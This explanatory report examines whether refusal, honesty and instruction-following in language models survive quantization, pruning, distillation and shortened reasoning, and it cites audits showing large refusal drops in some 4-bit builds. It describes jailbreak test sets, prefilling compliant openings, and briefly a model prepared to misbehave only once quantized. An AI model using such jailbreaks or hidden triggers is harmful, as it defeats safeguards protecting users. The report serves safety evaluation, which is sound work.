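# Do Safety Behaviors Survive When Models Run with Reduced Compute or Reasoning Budgets?

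## Ways to run a model on less compute, and how safety behavior is measured

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and for each token it runs its input through billions of stored numbers called weights. This takes a lot of memory and arithmetic, so people who run models look for ways to use less. They store the weights less precisely, remove some of them, train a smaller model to imitate the large one, or let the model write less reasoning before it answers. Developers usually test a model's safety before release, checking whether it refuses dangerous requests, is honest, and follows its instructions. Those tests measure the version the developer ran, but users often get a different one.

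Chat models on phones and laptops are usually compressed copies, often made by a third party with a single command, as Kaya (2026) notes in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* Whoever makes the copy tends to test whether it is still capable but just assume it still refuses harmful requests. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) also describes teams inferring from stable accuracy and coherence scores that the model is still safe.

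It is harder to check how a hosted model is being run. A company that serves a model over the internet may compress it to cut costs, possibly without telling its customers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) set out to detect this from the outside in *Model Equality Testing*. *Token Arena* (2026), a benchmark of hosted services, compares each provider's outputs with those of the model's own developer and flags large undisclosed differences. Even when the weights stay the same, the amount of reasoning can change without the customer changing any setting. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Effort* gives "medium" as the default reasoning level for Claude Opus 5.5, while earlier Opus models defaulted to "high", so a customer who upgrades and keeps the default gets one level less.

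### Rounding the weights

Developers commonly release a model's weights as 16-bit numbers. *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) reports that the 175 billion weights of OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 take up 326 gigabytes at that precision. Quantization stores the weights, or the numbers the model computes, with fewer bits, which rounds each value. A number with *b* bits can take 2<sup>*b*</sup> values, so a 4-bit weight can take sixteen.

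The simplest method is round-to-nearest. The software picks a step size, divides each weight by it, and stores the nearest whole number. When the model runs, the software multiplies each stored number by the step size. With a step of 0.1, the weights 0.12, -0.33 and 0.70 become 1, -3 and 7, and the model computes with 0.1, -0.3 and 0.7. The rounding error is the difference between the original weights and the quantized ones, here 0.02, -0.03 and 0.

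Four bits can hold the whole numbers from -8 to 7, so 0.70 is the largest weight that this step can represent. If the next weight is 2.1, the step has to grow to 0.3, and the first three weights become 0, -0.3 and 0.6. The large weight has caused a small one to be rounded to zero. To limit this effect, quantizers divide the weights into groups, often of 32 or 64, and give each group its own step, called its scale. An outlier then increases the rounding error only in its own group. Many formats also store an offset for each group, which helps when the weights do not center on zero.

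Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, gives the standard approximation for how rounding error depends on the number of bits, *b*. If the weights in a group lie between -*a* and *a*, the step Δ between rounded values is about 2*a*/(2<sup>*b*</sup> - 1). If the errors are spread evenly over one step, their variance is Δ²/12. Adding one bit roughly halves the step and cuts the variance to about a quarter. The formula treats rounding error as random for convenience, but the same method applied to the same weights produces the same errors every time.

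Scales and offsets also take up space, so "4-bit" formats use more than four bits per weight. In the main format Kaya tests, each group of 64 weights has 32 bits of scale and offset, for a total of 4.5 bits per weight. With groups of 32 weights, the total is 5.0 bits per weight.

Several refinements of round-to-nearest appear throughout the literature:

- GPTQ rounds the weights a column at a time and, after each rounding, adjusts the weights it has not yet reached so that the layer's output on some sample text changes as little as possible.
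- AWQ looks at which weight channels matter most, judging by the signals that pass through them on sample text, and scales those channels up before rounding so that they lose less (*AWQ* (2023) puts the share of weights that most need protection at 1%).
- GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers, and it comes in variants with names like Q4_0 and Q4_K_M; the "K" variants arrange weights in blocks of 256, split each block into smaller groups, and often quantize the scales too.
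- KV-cache quantization leaves the weights alone and rounds the attention state that a model keeps for the text it has already read, which saves memory in long conversations.

Two copies with the same number of bits per weight can therefore contain different weights. Kaya's GPTQ and AWQ copies have the same storage format as the round-to-nearest copy and differ only in the stored values. Because a model can have more than one 4-bit version, this report uses "build" to mean a particular compressed copy, made with one method and one set of settings. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, asks for similar precision in reporting, since even a different version of the software that runs the model can change what a test measures.

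### Removing weights, and training smaller models

Pruning removes weights, layers or other parts of a trained model. Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero wherever they seem to matter least. This can preserve accuracy fairly well, but chips have difficulty using scattered zeros to run faster. The semi-structured "2:4" pattern requires two zeros in every run of four weights, a regularity that some graphics processors can use to speed up computation. Structured pruning removes whole units, such as layers or attention heads, which makes the model smaller on any hardware but usually does more damage. *UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026), a comparison of compression methods, tests two popular pruning algorithms, SparseGPT and Wanda, with half the weights removed. This is a much more drastic change than rounding every weight to one of 256 values, though both are called "compression".

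Distillation trains a student model, usually smaller, to imitate the outputs of a teacher. The student may learn from text the teacher generated, or it may learn to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. The probabilities carry more information because they also show which other tokens were nearly as likely. Developers often combine distillation with pruning by pruning a large model to get a small one, then distilling the original into it. Von Rad and colleagues restrict their comparison to students derived from the teacher in this way.

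Unlike a quantized or pruned model, which starts from weights that have already been through safety training, a distilled student may never go through that training itself. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a four-stage training process for the largest models and distillation for the small ones, which takes a tenth of the computing time. A student trained this way can learn to refuse only to the extent that the teacher's outputs on the training prompts include refusals, and there may be few of these if the prompts are mostly mathematics and code.

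### Shortening the reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning can run to tens of thousands of tokens, and longer replies take more compute, so shortening it is an obvious way to save compute. A reasoning budget is the amount of reasoning a model may generate before it must answer. There are three main ways to shorten the reasoning, and they intervene at different points.

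An effort setting, such as low, medium or high, guides how much a model reasons without fixing a length. OpenAI offers levels from "none" to "max", though not every model accepts every level. Anthropic calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At a low level, Claude still reasons about hard enough problems, but less than it would at a higher level. Anthropic's setting also affects the visible reply and tool use, so lowering it can make tool calls fewer and terser. Google's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* likewise describes that model's levels as relative guidelines. Defaults vary within a single product line. Google Cloud lists "medium" for Gemini 3.7 Flash, while the general default for Gemini 3 is "high". Testers should report the number of tokens the model actually used as well as the effort level, because the level doesn't fix that number.

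Truncation cuts the reasoning off from outside and makes the model give its current best answer at once. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, do this by inserting the special token that normally marks the end of reasoning, sometimes followed by the words "Final Answer:". They call the technique budget forcing. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes a variant that inserts a sentence, written as if by the model, saying that the user's time is limited and it must answer now. Because such a sentence might change the answer by itself, *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), a study of how reasoning affects the reading of "some" and "or", runs a second version with only the end marker. Studies of refusal under truncation have the same problem, since a model under apparent time pressure may behave differently from one that has simply reasoned less.

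Evaluators sometimes have to truncate a model's reasoning. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes small Qwen models that never stopped reasoning on some prompts, so the evaluators cut off their reasoning after 32,000 tokens.

Truncation is different from a cap on total output, though the two are easily confused. The cap covers the reasoning and the reply together, and the model stops when it reaches the limit. OpenAI warns that such a cap can end a response before any visible text appears. Careless scoring counts that blank as a wrong answer in a mathematics test but as a safe response in a test of harmful requests. Verma recommends that testers report the share of replies that hit the cap, which exposes the problem.

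The third way is to train the model to be brief. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares three versions of this training. All three use reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and becomes more likely to produce answers like those that earned a high reward.

ThinkPrune sets a fixed length limit during training and rewards a correct answer only if it fits within the limit, so the model has no incentive to shorten responses that already fit. L1 puts a target length in the prompt and penalizes responses that are longer or shorter than the target. Its reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus α × |target - length|, where α sets how harsh the penalty is. The last method, a group length penalty, samples several responses to one problem and compares their lengths.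 Among correct responses, the shortest gets the largest bonus and the longest gets a penalty, while wrong responses never get a bonus for being short.

Unlike effort settings and truncation, training for brevity changes the model's weights. Lewis-Lim and colleagues apply all three rewards to competition mathematics, and each reward depends on correctness and length. The rewards don't measure refusal or honesty, so any change in those behaviors is a side effect.

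### Scoring refusal

A refusal is a reply that declines to give what the user asked for. Harmful compliance is giving substantive help with a request the model should refuse, such as giving working instructions for a weapon. Over-refusal is refusing a harmless request, such as a question about how to "kill" a stuck computer process.

To measure harmful compliance, Kaya uses 562 plainly harmful requests and, separately, harmful requests from WildJailbreak, which use the disguises and role-play (jailbreaks) that people rely on to get around refusals. Measuring over-refusal requires harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as the 250 in XSTest and the 210 innocent requests in WildJailbreak that are written in the style of a jailbreak. In one of Kaya's two settings, the model chooses how to begin its reply. In the other, the tester writes the first few words of a compliant answer and lets the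 model continue, to see how easily a refusal gives way.

Testers then have to label thousands of replies. The crudest way is to search for phrases like "I can't help with that". This misses cases where the model apologizes and then helps anyway, and it fails completely if the tester has already written the reply's opening words. Most recent studies use an automated judge, a second language model that labels each reply in light of the request. Kaya's main judge labels replies as complying, partly complying, not complying or incoherent, and the first two count as harmful compliance. A second judge, Llama Guard 3, classifies replies as safe or unsafe. When a model fulfills a fairly mild request, the first judge counts the reply as harmful compliance but the second may label it safe, so rates from studies with different judges are not directly comparable.

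Human labels serve mainly as a check on the judge. von Rad and colleagues compare their judges with human annotation on 200 items and find that GPT-4o agrees with people on 97% and a smaller specialized classifier on 91%. Kaya uses human labels where they are most informative, on every pair of replies, one from the original and one from the build, that the judge labeled differently, plus a random sample of the pairs it labeled the same. The labeler does not know which reply came from which version. Replies cut off by an output cap cause particular trouble, because a judge may count a reply as harmful only if the harmful content appears in it, while a person counts a reply that has clearly begun to deliver that content.

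The rates of harmful compliance and over-refusal mean little on their own. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score for harmful compliance, and so does one so damaged by compression that it produces gibberish, so a separate label for incoherence is useful. For example, a compressed model might comply with 20 of 100 jailbreak prompts where the original complied with 40, but also refuse 30 of 100 harmless lookalikes where the original refused 10. It refuses more of both kinds of prompt, so these results don't show that it is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Averaging the two measures into one safety score doesn't solve this problem, because a gain on one can cancel a loss on the other. *UNICOMP* averages jailbreak resistance, refusal of misuse and avoidance of exaggerated caution into its safety score, and the separate components are more informative.

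### Scoring honesty and instruction-following

Honesty covers several behaviors that need different tests. One is giving true answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. The usual benchmark for this is TruthfulQA, whose multiple-choice score depends on how much probability the model gives to the true options. Another is avoiding sycophancy, the tendency to change an answer to please the user. The tester asks the same question with and without a hint of what the user would like to hear and checks whether the answer changes.

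A model benefits from admitting uncertainty only if wrong answers score lower than abstentions. Under plain accuracy both score zero, so guessing can't lower the model's score. *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Nogueira, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and -*p* for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability *c* has an expected score of *c* - *p*(1 - *c*) if it answers, so it should answer only when *c* is above *p*/(1 + *p*). This threshold is one half when *p* = 1 and falls to zero when *p* = 0, where the rule is the same as plain accuracy.

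Instruction-following is the easiest of these behaviors to score. Benchmarks such as IFEval and IFBench use instructions that a short program can verify, such as a minimum word count or a forbidden letter, so they don't need a judge. But these cover only a narrow range of instructions. A model can be good at meeting word counts and still, halfway through a conversation, stop following the deploying company's instruction never to discuss a certain subject.

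### Comparing two versions

To compare a model with a version that uses less compute, testers run both on the same prompts. The shift is the net change in the rate of a behavior, and the churn is the share of prompts whose label changes in either direction. If 8 prompts out of 100 go from refusal to compliance and 6 go the other way, the shift in compliance is +2 percentage points and the churn is 14%. Deciding how many prompts to test and how large a shift should cause concern is part of the statistical design.

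The judge's mistakes cancel out in a before-and-after comparison only if they affect both versions equally. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) expresses the measured change as the true change plus the change in the instrument's error. For example, if both versions comply with half of all harmful requests, the judge might miss one in five of the original's harmful replies but two in five of the compressed version's, perhaps because the compressed version's replies ramble more and hit the output cap more often. The measured rates would then be 40% and 30%, and the compressed version would appear ten points safer even though it complies just as often. Detecting this requires checking the judge against human labels on replies from both versions, not only the original.

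## What the theory of anytime algorithms and metareasoning predicts

In the late 1980s, researchers were building robots and medical decision systems. Their programs could make good decisions given enough time to compute, but often had to act sooner. Limiting a language model's reasoning creates a similar problem. The researchers worked out how the quality of a decision depends on how much computation goes into it, and when a program should stop computing and act. The definitions and theorems are theirs, but they weren't writing about chatbots, so any application to refusal, honesty or tool use is an inference that experiments have to test.

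### Procedures that can stop early

In *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, Dean and Boddy (1988) imagine a robot beside a conveyor belt. Objects appear at irregular intervals, and the robot has to classify each one and react before the object reaches the end of the belt. The longer the robot analyzes an image, the more likely it is to classify the object correctly, but a correct answer is useless once the object has gone. The robot therefore needs procedures that make good use of whatever time it has.

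Dean and Boddy coined the term "anytime algorithm" for a procedure that a scheduler can suspend and resume with almost no overhead. The algorithm returns an answer whenever it is stopped, and its answers improve with time in a regular way. A performance profile is a curve that gives the expected quality of the answer for each amount of computation.

Profiles differ in shape. With one-shot improvement, a procedure has no value until a fixed time has passed, and full value after that. If time runs out sooner, the robot falls back on a default reaction. With diminishing returns, quality keeps rising, but each extra second adds no more than the one before. A robot with several objects to classify can then get very close to the best schedule by giving each small slice of time to the object whose profile is currently steepest.

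Dean and Boddy assume that more deliberation never makes the outcome worse, a property called monotonicity. In *Scheduling Real-Time, Periodic Jobs Using Imprecise Results*, Liu, Lin and Natarajan (1987) define a process as monotone if its intermediate results never become less accurate as it spends more time. A programmer can often guarantee this by having the program keep its best result so far, but the program then needs a way to tell which result is best.

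*Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 1987) defines graceful degradation using the resource fraction, the computation a program spends divided by what a complete analysis would need. A program degrades gracefully if the value of its answer falls continuously as this fraction shrinks. Because computers work in discrete steps, Horvitz also allows a weaker condition, in which a change of δ in the resource fraction may change the value by at most ε. A tester could set a similar condition for a language model, for example that cutting the reasoning budget by a tenth must never raise harmful compliance by more than one percentage point.

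A refusal rate can meet this condition even when individual replies change abruptly. Suppose the harm in each of 1,000 requests takes a different amount of reasoning to spot, anywhere from 50 to 2,000 tokens. The model then complies with each request below some threshold and refuses above it, which is a one-shot profile. The refusal rate over all 1,000 requests still falls only a little with each small cut in the budget, but every request that switches from refusal to compliance gets a full harmful answer.

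### Defaults and mandatory parts

Horvitz describes an automated intensive-care system that must decide whether to give a patient with respiratory symptoms a costly treatment. A simulation eventually produces the most precise estimate of what is wrong, and a simplified model produces a rougher estimate sooner. As the case becomes more urgent, the best choice shifts from the simulation to the simplified model. If the patient's blood pressure suddenly collapses, a stored rule may be better than both because it needs hardly any computation and is available immediately, even though it never improves with time.

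Engineers of systems with strict deadlines went further and built the division into the task. Chung, Liu and Lin (1990), in *Scheduling Periodic Jobs That Allow Imprecise Results*, split each task into a mandatory part and then an optional part. The mandatory part must finish before the deadline, or the system has failed. The optional part refines the result, and the scheduler can discard whatever is unfinished at the deadline. Liu, Lin and colleagues (1991), in *Algorithms for scheduling imprecise computations*, call this graceful degradation, because the user gets an approximate answer of acceptable quality when there is no time for the exact one.

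Nothing in an ordinary reasoning model makes its safety check mandatory and the rest of its reasoning optional. The model reasons in a single stream of text, where a check for harm may come first, last or not at all, and a token limit can cut the stream off at any point. A developer who wants the check to be mandatory has to make it so, perhaps by training the model to assess the request first or by running a separate check that the reasoning budget doesn't affect.

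### Contracts and interruptions

Whether a procedure receives its time limit at the start also matters. An interruptible algorithm can stop at any moment and return an answer. A contract algorithm takes the available time as an input and may have nothing to return until that time is up. Similarly, someone who plans to spend a day on a memo but has to stop after an hour may have only notes, though they could have planned a shorter memo if they had known the limit. Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues (2002), in *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors*, observe that contract algorithms are often easier to design and interruptible ones easier to use.

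Russell and Zilberstein (1991), in *Composing Real-Time Systems*, found a general way to turn a contract algorithm into an interruptible one. The system runs the contract algorithm with a time limit of 1, then again with limits of 2, 4, 8 and so on, and keeps the result of the last finished run. These runs end at times 1, 3, 7 and 15. The worst moment for an interruption is just before a run ends, because the time spent on that run is wasted. Just before time 15, the longest finished run has length 4, so the system has taken almost 3.75 times as long as a single contract of that length.

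Just before the run of length 2<sup>*n*</sup> ends, the elapsed time is 2<sup>*n*+1</sup> - 1 and the longest finished run has length 2<sup>*n*-1</sup>. The ratio of elapsed time to that length is 4 - 1/2<sup>*n*-1</sup>, which approaches 4 but never reaches it. *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (2024) defines a schedule's acceleration ratio as the worst such ratio over all interruption times.

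Doubling is the best choice. If each run is *r* times as long as the one before, the ratio approaches *r*²/(*r* - 1), which has its minimum of 4 at *r* = 2 and is 4.5 at both *r* = 1.5 and *r* = 3. Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing (1999) proved in *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms* that no sequence of runs on one processor can achieve a lower ratio, even if the run lengths don't grow by a constant factor. According to *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025), doubling schedules are the only ones that reach 4, under very mild assumptions.

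Bernstein and colleagues extend the result to several processors working in parallel. With two processors, the best ratio falls to about 2.6. This shortens the wait but doesn't reduce total computation, since two processors running for 2.6 units of time use 5.2 units of processor time.

A model with an effort setting resembles a contract algorithm because it receives the setting before it starts. Training can therefore teach it to reason differently at a low setting, for example by going straight to the most important question. The resemblance is loose, since the setting doesn't fix a length. L1, the training method that puts a target length in the prompt, fits the formal definition more closely. Truncation resembles an interruption, and the reasoning it cuts off would often have continued much longer. If a model works out how to answer before considering whether it should, cutting off its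 reasoning halfway may remove the entire check, whereas a low effort setting could leave a shorter check in place.

The doubling schedule could make truncation safer. A system could store the model's complete verdict from a 250-token run, then try again with 500 and 1,000 tokens. If it has to stop early, it uses the last finished verdict instead of forcing a new one from incomplete reasoning. This could take up to four times as many tokens as a single run of the right length, and less if later runs can reuse earlier work, which Bernstein and colleagues leave for future research. But the four-to-one guarantee assumes monotonicity. If longer reasoning leads the model from a sound refusal to a bad answer, the system will discard the refusal.

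### When more computation is worth its cost

Metareasoning means deciding how much to compute, and on what, before acting. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave its central rule in 1991. A program compares the action it would choose now with the action it expects to choose after more computation, and it continues only if the expected improvement is greater than the cost. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, write the value of a computation *c* as

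VOC(*c*, *b*) = E[max<sub>*a*′</sub> E(*U*(*a*′) | *b*′) - max<sub>*a*</sub> E(*U*(*a*) | *b*)] - cost(*c*).

*b* is the program's current belief state, *b*′ is its belief state after the computation, and *U* is the utility of an action. The outer average is over the possible results of the computation, because the actual result isn't known in advance. If no available computation has a positive value, the program should stop computing and act.

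Computation has value only when it might change the action. *Rational Deployment of CSP Heuristics* (2011) applies this rule to constraint-satisfaction search. It calculates the gain by using the new information to compare the old choice with the new one. If they are the same, the gain is zero, however much information the computation produced.

Here is an invented example. A model recognizes the harm in 20% of harmful requests if it reasons for 100 tokens, in 60% at 500 tokens, in 80% at 1,000 and in 85% at 2,000. A missed harm costs 100 units and each token costs 0.0005. The expected cost per request is the cost of missed harm plus the cost of tokens:

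| Reasoning budget | Harm recognized | Cost if 1% of requests are harmful | Cost if 5% are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 20% | 0.80 + 0.05 = 0.85 | 4.00 + 0.05 = 4.05 |
| 500 tokens | 60% | 0.40 + 0.25 = **0.65** | 2.00 + 0.25 = 2.25 |
| 1,000 tokens | 80% | 0.20 + 0.50 = 0.70 | 1.00 + 0.50 = **1.50** |
| 2,000 tokens | 85% | 0.15 + 1.00 = 1.15 | 0.75 + 1.00 = 1.75 |

Among these budgets, 500 tokens is best if 1% of requests are harmful and 1,000 is best if 5% are. The switch comes at 1.25%, where the extra 500 tokens prevent just enough harm to justify using them. The two columns have the same model and performance profile and differ only in the share of harmful requests, so a budget that suits one product may be too small for another that attracts more misuse.

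Now suppose the developer chooses the budget using ordinary questions. The model answers 85% of them correctly at 100 tokens, 95% at 500 and 96% at 1,000, and each wrong answer adds a loss of 5 units. The total expected losses are 0.80, 0.50 and 0.70, so the developer picks 500 tokens. If 5% of real requests are harmful, the model then misses harm in 2% of all requests, compared with 1% at 1,000 tokens. The developer could not see this from the accuracy test, because accuracy on ordinary questions barely improves beyond 500 tokens.

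The rule can also determine when the model should stop on a single request. If 5% of requests are harmful and the model has found nothing wrong after 500 tokens, the chance of harm is still about 2%, assuming no false alarms. Another 500 tokens would reveal half of the remaining harmful cases. This would reduce the expected loss by about 1.03 units and add 0.25 units for the extra tokens, so the model should continue. If only 1% of requests are harmful, the reduction would be about 0.20 units, so the model should stop.

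A calculation of a computation's value has to look far enough ahead. Suppose the first 50 tokens of reasoning only restate the request. They can't change the action, so a rule that values each step on its own stops immediately and never reaches the useful part. *Learning to select computations* (2017) avoids this by defining the value of a computation as what the program gains by doing it and then continuing optimally, minus a penalty for all the computation in the sequence. Working out that value also takes computation. Horvitz notes that a designer has to limit the effort spent on metareasoning, because otherwise the program could reason about its metareasoning, and so on forever. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, examine when metareasoning is worth doing.

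De Sabbata and colleagues turned the rule into a training method for language models. They reward a piece of reasoning for how much it raises the probability of the correct answer, minus a penalty for each token. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way used an average of 146 reasoning tokens per question and scored 63.5% on questions about science, common sense, mathematics and logic. With a standard training method that rewards only correct answers, the average was 215 tokens and the score was 61.9%. Their trained models also shortened their reasoning more on easy questions than on hard ones.

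This reward is based on correct answers to ordinary questions, so it can't reflect the serious harm that rare harmful requests can cause. Matching the amount of reasoning to how hard a question seems adds another risk, because a well-disguised harmful request looks like an easy, ordinary one. A model that has learned to save tokens on easy questions may therefore reason least about the requests where a closer look would matter most. De Sabbata and colleagues didn't test this, but testers could compare how much such a model reasons about disguised harmful requests and about harmless requests of the same kind.

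*Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys ways to control systems made up of several anytime algorithms. A model that has to both assess a request and write a good reply faces a similar control problem, since tokens it uses for one are not available for the other. If training rewards only the quality of the reply, a tight budget is likely to shorten the assessment first.

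### Predictions for language models

**Behaviors with a safe default should hold at any budget.** A safe default is a response, such as declining or asking, that is available before any reasoning and acceptable if computation stops. When a user plainly asks for instructions to build a bomb, no amount of reasoning should change the refusal, so under the value-of-computation rule, skipping the reasoning loses nothing. If a model refused plainly harmful requests less often as its budget shrank, this would be evidence that it had been using reasoning to decide even the obvious cases.

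The prediction applies only when the quick response is the safe one. A chat model's quick response to most requests is to help. A harmful request that looks harmless also triggers that response, and the model then needs reasoning to override it.

**Safety behaviors that depend on inference should improve as the budget grows, but by less with each increase.** Examples include noticing that a series of innocent-looking questions adds up to instructions for making a weapon, or checking a claim that the user has stated as fact. Over-refusal should decline in the same way, since a model may need some reasoning to recognize that "killing" a computer process hurts no one. A shorter budget should therefore cause more harmful compliance on disguised requests and more refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Because these errors change the overall refusal rate in opposite directions,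 it might stay nearly the same.

**Truncation should do more damage than a low effort setting at the same length.** In the classical theory, an interruptible algorithm built from contract algorithms is never better than a single contract algorithm of the same total length, and usually worse. Testing this prediction in language models requires comparing runs that actually use the same number of tokens. Truncation should also do less damage to models that assess the request in their first few sentences than to models that leave it until the end. If low effort turns out to do as much damage as truncation, the model has probably learned to write less without learning what to keep.

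**For irreversible actions, stopping is better than acting on a gradually worse decision.** Horvitz defines an action as an irrevocable commitment of something valuable. This definition fits an AI agent that deletes files or sends payments better than a chatbot, whose mistakes a reader may still catch.

Suppose that deleting a folder gains 1 unit if it is the right folder and loses 100 if it isn't, while asking the user loses 0.5. If the agent is 99.5% sure, deleting is worth about +0.5 on average, so it should delete. At 98%, deleting is worth about -1, so it should ask. The best action changes at roughly 98.5%. As the reasoning budget shrinks and the agent becomes less sure, the best achievable value declines smoothly, but the best action switches abruptly from deleting to asking. A well-designed agent should therefore ask more often on a smaller budget. An agent that kept deleting just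 as often, with slightly more mistakes, might appear to degrade gracefully while making a poor choice each time.

### Where the analogy fails

Language models are not designed to reason monotonically, with each paragraph leaving the answer at least as good as before, and they have no dependable way to recognize their best answer so far. Whether quality rises or falls with more reasoning can also depend on the scoring. Nogueira and colleagues had a model answer 30 competition mathematics problems, abstaining whenever it was less than 99% certain. With no penalty for wrong answers, the score was highest at about 31,000 reasoning tokens. When a wrong answer lost as many points as a right one gained, the score peaked at 6.9 after 11,000 tokens and had fallen to -0.8 by 31,000. With more reasoning, the model became certain of many wrong answers that it would have withheld earlier. Longer reasoning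 might similarly make a model better at detecting hidden harm but less likely to express doubt.

Many stopping rules also assume that an answer is final once it stops changing. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, tested this assumption for self-consensus, a method that pauses a model's reasoning at intervals, prompts it for its current answer, and stops the reasoning once enough recent answers agree. They tried 3,520 versions of the rule, varying how many recent answers it compares, what share must agree and how often it pauses. They replayed these on saved reasoning from two models over three sets of mathematics problems, so that the rules couldn't influence the reasoning.

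They had set three acceptance standards in advance. The strictest required a rule to save at least 10% of tokens while losing at most 1 percentage point of accuracy, and the loosest required it to save 30% while losing at most 3.5 points. None of the 3,520 rules met any of them. Only 40 kept the loss within 1 point, and the best of those saved just 0.2% of tokens.

In one case, the model gave 37 as its answer ten times in a row before reaching the correct answer, 46. A rule that waits for three matching answers would have stopped it after 256 tokens. Waiting for twelve saved 32% of tokens overall, but 216 of the stops, about one in nine, returned an answer that the model abandoned when allowed to continue. Of these, 155 prevented a correction, only 16 kept a right answer that the model would later have lost, and the other 45 replaced one wrong answer with another. Requiring thirty matching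 answers still left 7% of stops on abandoned answers and saved only 8% of tokens.

This is partly because a model asked for an answer will give one whether or not its reasoning has reached it. Mo and colleagues paused the same reasoning at the same points and asked for an answer in two wordings. The two answers differed 54% of the time in the first tenth of the reasoning, compared with 16% in the final third. Early stopping can still work with a better signal. DEER, which stops when the model is confident in a trial answer at a natural break in its reasoning, met all three standards. The setting that met the strictest standard lost 0.33 points while saving 28%.

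All these problems were competition mathematics, so the figures don't carry over directly to refusal, but the mechanism plausibly does. If a model judges early on that a request is fine and keeps that judgment, the reason may be that it was asked before it had considered the request. A model whose reasoning is truncated is asked for an answer in much the same way, so a test of refusal under truncation should vary the wording used to ask for the answer at the cutoff.

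The analogy with anytime algorithms is weakest for compression. Shortening the reasoning runs the same program for less time, but quantization, pruning and distillation produce a different program, which may run for just as long. A 4-bit build that reasons for 10,000 tokens moves toward the answer its own weights lead to, not toward the original model's answer. A tester can still plot refusal against bits per weight, but each point represents a separate model, and no theorem guarantees that refusal rises with precision. Whether rounding the weights turns a particular refusal into compliance depends on how strongly the original model favored refusing, not on the time available.

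*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) offers bounded optimality, a more suitable concept for compression. A program is bounded-optimal if it is the best one that a given machine can run. The best chat model that fits on a phone might keep all of a larger model's refusals and lose some of its knowledge of chemistry. Rounding the larger model's weights doesn't search for that model. Distillation searches among small models, but only for the one that best imitates the teacher on the training prompts.

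The prediction about safe defaults also doesn't carry over to quantization. Shortening a model's reasoning leaves the weights that produce its quick refusals unchanged, but quantization rounds them along with all the others. A quantized model might therefore comply with a plainly harmful request that the original would refuse without reasoning, and a larger reasoning budget might not fix this.

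## Refusal in quantized models compared with their originals

Researchers can test directly whether quantization weakens refusal by giving the original and quantized models the same harmful requests and comparing how often each refuses. According to *Silent Alarm* (2026), early work by Hong and colleagues (2024) found that compression could either weaken or strengthen refusal, and that 4-bit quantization sometimes preserved or improved a model's trustworthiness. Later audits are much larger, but their results for 4-bit models still conflict. These audits test ordinary quantization, but an attacker can also prepare a model that behaves well until someone quantizes it.

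### The largest drops

Sahil Kadadekar's audit, *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, reports the most alarming figures. It covers six models with 1.2 to 7.6 billion parameters, in 51 combinations of model and format. Forty are GGUF files, at up to seven levels of precision from 16 bits per weight down to about 2.5. The other eleven are 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ builds. The audit tested each combination on 735 prompts for quality, such as summarizing and coding, and 468 for safety. Of the safety prompts, 220 measure refusal: 100 plainly harmful requests and 120 jailbreaks.

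Kadadekar looked for builds that would pass a quality check even though they refuse much less than the original. The main definition requires that quality fall no more than 2 percentage points below the baseline while refusal falls by at least 10 points. Nine builds met it, and a tenth met a looser version that allows quality to fall by up to 5 points. In these ten, refusal fell by 11 to 68 points. Seven were AWQ or GPTQ builds, and the other three were GGUF files at 2 or 3 bits.

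Q4_K_M, a common GGUF format, has only slightly more bits per weight than AWQ and GPTQ, but it changed refusal rates much less. When a language model judged the replies, no Q4_K_M file changed its refusal rate by more than 3 points, while the largest changes were 57 points for AWQ and 51 for GPTQ. By keyword matching, the original Llama 3.2 1B refused 94% of the time, the Q4_K_M file 90%, the AWQ build 32%, and the GPTQ build 25%. The file with about 2.5 bits per weight refused 37% of the time, more than the AWQ and GPTQ builds, so bits per weight can't explain the order.

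The ten published drops come from the keyword counts. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026), from Kadadekar's research program, also gives the judge's figures for eight of these builds:

| Build | Refusal by keywords | Refusal by judge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, GPTQ | 93.6% → 25.5% | 100% → 55.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, AWQ | 93.6% → 31.8% | 100% → 62.6% |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | 58.6% → 3.2% | 70.0% → 41.9% |
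| Llama 3.2 3B, AWQ | 76.4% → 53.6% | 100% → 77.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, GPTQ | 76.4% → 55.5% | 100% → 78.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 3-bit GGUF | 93.6% → 80.0% | 100% → 96.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 2-bit GGUF | 93.2% → 80.9% | 99.8% → 96.1% |
| Mistral 7B, 2-bit GGUF | 23.6% → 12.3% | 91.3% → 82.9% |

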